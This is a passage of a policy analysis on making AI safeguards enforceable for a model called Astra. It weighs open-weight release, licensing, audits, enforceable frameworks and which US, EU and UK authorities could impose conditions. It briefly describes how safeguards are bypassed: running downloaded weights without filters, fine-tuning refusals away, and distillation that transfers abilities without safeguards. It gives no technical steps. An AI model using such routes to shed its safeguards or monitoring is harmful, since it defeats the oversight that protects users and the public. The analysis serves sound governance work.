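The drafts assume OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls and can therefore update the filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them.

Binding conditions on safeguards don't work for copies that people have already downloaded. A user can run the model without a filter or monitor, and can often train it further until it stops refusing. An authority could fine the developer and order it to take down the original file, but nobody could recall every copy. Restoring the last version that passed would have no effect on someone who prefers the unsafe version.

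Any useful condition has to come before publication. The authority could require the developer to test the model with its refusals trained away, because attackers will have that version. If it could carry out serious attacks, the developer would have to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability first. After publication, the authority could still require warnings and help in fixing the software flaws the model can exploit, but this would limit the damage without restoring control.

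Developers that keep their weights private face a weaker version of the same problem. None of the three conditions would bind a thief who copied Astra's weights. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, which can give the new model some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts to distill its models.

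### Licenses, audits and enforceable frameworks

Proposals for making AI safeguards more binding differ mainly in who decides what is safe enough:

| Approach | Who sets the standard | Who checks | If OpenAI loosens its cyber filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | A public agency | The agency, before release and afterward | The agency can enforce the license's terms or withdraw it |
| Audit | Whoever wrote the rules the auditor applies | An outside auditor, often once a year | The auditor reports it, but someone else has to act |
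| Enforceable framework | The developer | The developer, unless the law adds an audit | The state can sue if the change breaks the framework |

Licensing most resembles environmental approval, because an agency could refuse permission or attach conditions to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency for the most capable models in US Senate testimony in May 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that September, but Congress has not created it. The agency would need staff who could judge a cyber filter, and it could delay useful models if it were slow or overcautious. Large companies might also cope with licensing better than smaller competitors.

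An audit needs less government expertise, but an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with an existing rule. OpenAI began a voluntary version on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that would assess OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These groups could do much of the checking in the draft conditions, provided the authority received their findings and OpenAI could not end their access.

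Enforceable frameworks are the easiest to adopt, and California already requires them, but the developer decides how much to promise. The approaches work better together. A public body could set the few outcomes that matter most, auditors could test whether the developer meets them, and a framework could cover the technical details that change every few weeks.

### Who could impose the conditions today?

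The European Commission comes closest. If OpenAI offered commitments like the three drafts in a formal dialogue about Astra's cyber risks, the Commission could make them binding, though it would still be unclear whether it could fine OpenAI for breaking them.

No American authority has a comparable power. California's Attorney General can enforce OpenAI's published framework, but he cannot add a test to it. He could secure the draft conditions through a settlement or court order in his current lawsuit, though that case is about testing and might not extend to a filter on a public product. The Federal Trade Commission could include the conditions in a consent order if it found that OpenAI had misled its customers.

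The US Department of Commerce could take a less obvious route by attaching conditions to export licenses. If it placed export controls on Astra, as the government did with Fable 5, it could require certain safeguards in return for permission to serve foreign users. But export law is meant to control who receives a technology, so it would be a poor basis for supervising a filter month by month, and it would do little about American users.

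The UK's AISI has the technical skill to run many of the tests, as its work on Astra shows. But it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order OpenAI to change a model.
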